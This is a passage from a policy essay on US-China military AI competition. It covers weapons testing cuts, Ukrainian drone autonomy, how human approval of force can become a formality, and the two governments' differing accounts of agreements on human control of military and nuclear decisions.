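Lin also describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will give a lasting advantage because the enemy won't respond. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads, known as MIRVs, and officials expected no rival to match them for a generation. The Soviet Union soon built its own, which worked well and could carry more warheads because the missiles were larger. Each side could now hope to destroy many enemy missiles with a few of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis and left both less safe.

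Military AI has had mixed results. The US Air Force uses it to predict failures in more than 3,000 aircraft. But an experimental system for recognising missiles was right only about 25% of the time when the viewing angle changed, and it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. These examples involve particular systems, and newer models may do much better.

Lin's examples show how excessive optimism arises but not how often, since he chose well-known disappointments. He also thinks people underestimate technology in the long run. In 1977, government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS, on the grounds that its users had not established that they needed it. A rival that had ignored GPS because of such doubts would have made a serious mistake.

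### Does testing spread with the weapon?

The United States could not have gained many safeguards by copying the Shahed, because a weapon's testing and rules of use aren't part of its airframe. The country that adopts the weapon has to supply them. American law requires weapons to pass field tests under realistic combat conditions, even if the design is foreign.

Testing is expensive, though. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%. The 2026 strategy also called for a "wartime approach" to delays in testing and certification.

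Ukraine's example seems to support such cuts for cheap drones flown mostly by people. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. This works because the drones are cheap, people fly most of them, and soldiers stop using models that fail. A country that applied the two-week timeline to an expensive autonomous aircraft would lack these conditions. Haste can cause problems even with simpler weapons, as when limited early testing left the Switchblade unprepared for Russian jamming.

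A state can see a rival's new drone on parade but not how thoroughly the rival tested it. Each side can therefore imagine that the other is cutting corners and use that as a reason to cut corners too.

### Human approval of the use of force

Keeping a person in constant control of a drone can be a serious disadvantage in battle, because the drone is lost if the enemy jams its radio link. Some Ukrainian drones have a guidance module, costing about $300, that lets them keep flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need about 125 to 143 drones to reach 100 targets, instead of 500 to 1,000.

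A person still chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears after the link to the weapon is lost. An army that gives up this last check gains so much that its enemy will be strongly tempted to do the same.

Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an officer needs ten minutes to check a target properly. Two people working eight-hour shifts could check almost 100 targets a day, while checking 5,000 would take more than 100 people. American forces attacked an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran, which would keep seven people busy. But if a military speeds up its targeting without adding people to check the results, it can keep its rule about human approval while each target gets less scrutiny, which would be another case of decoupling.

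American policy leaves a lot of room for this. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and Steckler calls it loose by design. He wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had to update it by September. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the more basic problem that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

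China's best-known public position comes from a diplomatic paper rather than an order to its armed forces. In 2018, China said at United Nations talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its paper described these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few generals would want such weapons, so banning them would restrict very little.

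### What the two governments wrote down

Human control of nuclear launch has spread further than the other two safeguards, at least as a promise. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said that a human would remain involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. At a meeting in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts.

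*The US Factor* argues that American principles, including this one, have influenced China's position. The timing is consistent with that, but China's leaders also had good reasons of their own for taking the position. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without permission, just as Soviet leaders didn't want their officers to. Both countries also gave up little by making the promise, because neither was known to be planning what it rules out.

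The two governments have gone less far on other weapons. Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it doesn't mention human control.

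Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a general to order an offensive and let AI choose every target in it.

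China's official account also differs. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says China and the United States should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is his proposal, not a joint agreement, and he does not mention weapons.

| Occasion | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
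| September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | Written list of results |
| November 2026, according to Bessent | Military decisions, or only the launch of major operations | A television interview |
| November 2026, according to China | Human control of AI in general | Xi's remarks in China's written account |

Neither government mentioned the agreement Bessent described in a written statement after the talks, and neither has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They have not said what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a list of targets without time to read it is "involved". Nor have they agreed on how to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner may be able to switch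 between the two with a software update.

Trump also rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). An informal understanding may have been the most he would accept.

### Is each side copying an exaggeration?

The United States and China each seem to be responding to an exaggerated picture of the other. Chinese writers treated scattered American documents as one programme and described their own forces as backward. According to *The US Factor*, many American analysts oversimplify China's AI policy as a top-down master plan, and some want the United States to adopt a similar national effort. The optimism Lin describes makes this worse, because foreign readers see the same confident claims that programme managers make to Congress. Soviet officials built the Buran shuttle partly because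 they couldn't believe that NASA's figures were simply too optimistic.

The United States and China can also mistake each other's reactions for independent evidence. If American reports persuaded China to invest in military AI, an American who cites China's investment as proof of AI's importance is partly citing those reports. Both sides can become more certain this way without learning whether the technology works.

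But copying can be rational even when a state's picture of its rival is probably wrong. Suppose matching a rival's weapon costs 10, and lacking it would mean a loss of 50 if it works. Matching it is worthwhile if the chance that it works is above 20%, so a general who is 70% sure the rival is boasting should still go ahead. This calculation leaves out the rival's response, though. If the rival matches every step, both may end up spending more for no advantage, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with MIRVs.

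The competition is also real. Maven and Ukraine's guidance modules have changed what armed forces can do, and China is evidently funding military AI as well as writing about it.

States copy one another on evidence of very different quality. The Americans copied the Shahed after years of watching it in combat. China's surge of interest in 2015–16 followed a speech, a board game and two policy reports, none of which showed that an AI weapon worked. The American push for speed also rests on thin evidence, since contract notices and strategy papers are a better guide to China's aims than to what its units can do. Hu and Steckler would reply that a country can't always wait for proof from a war. That is a good reason to experiment early, but it does little to justify cutting the tests that would show whether the experiments had worked.
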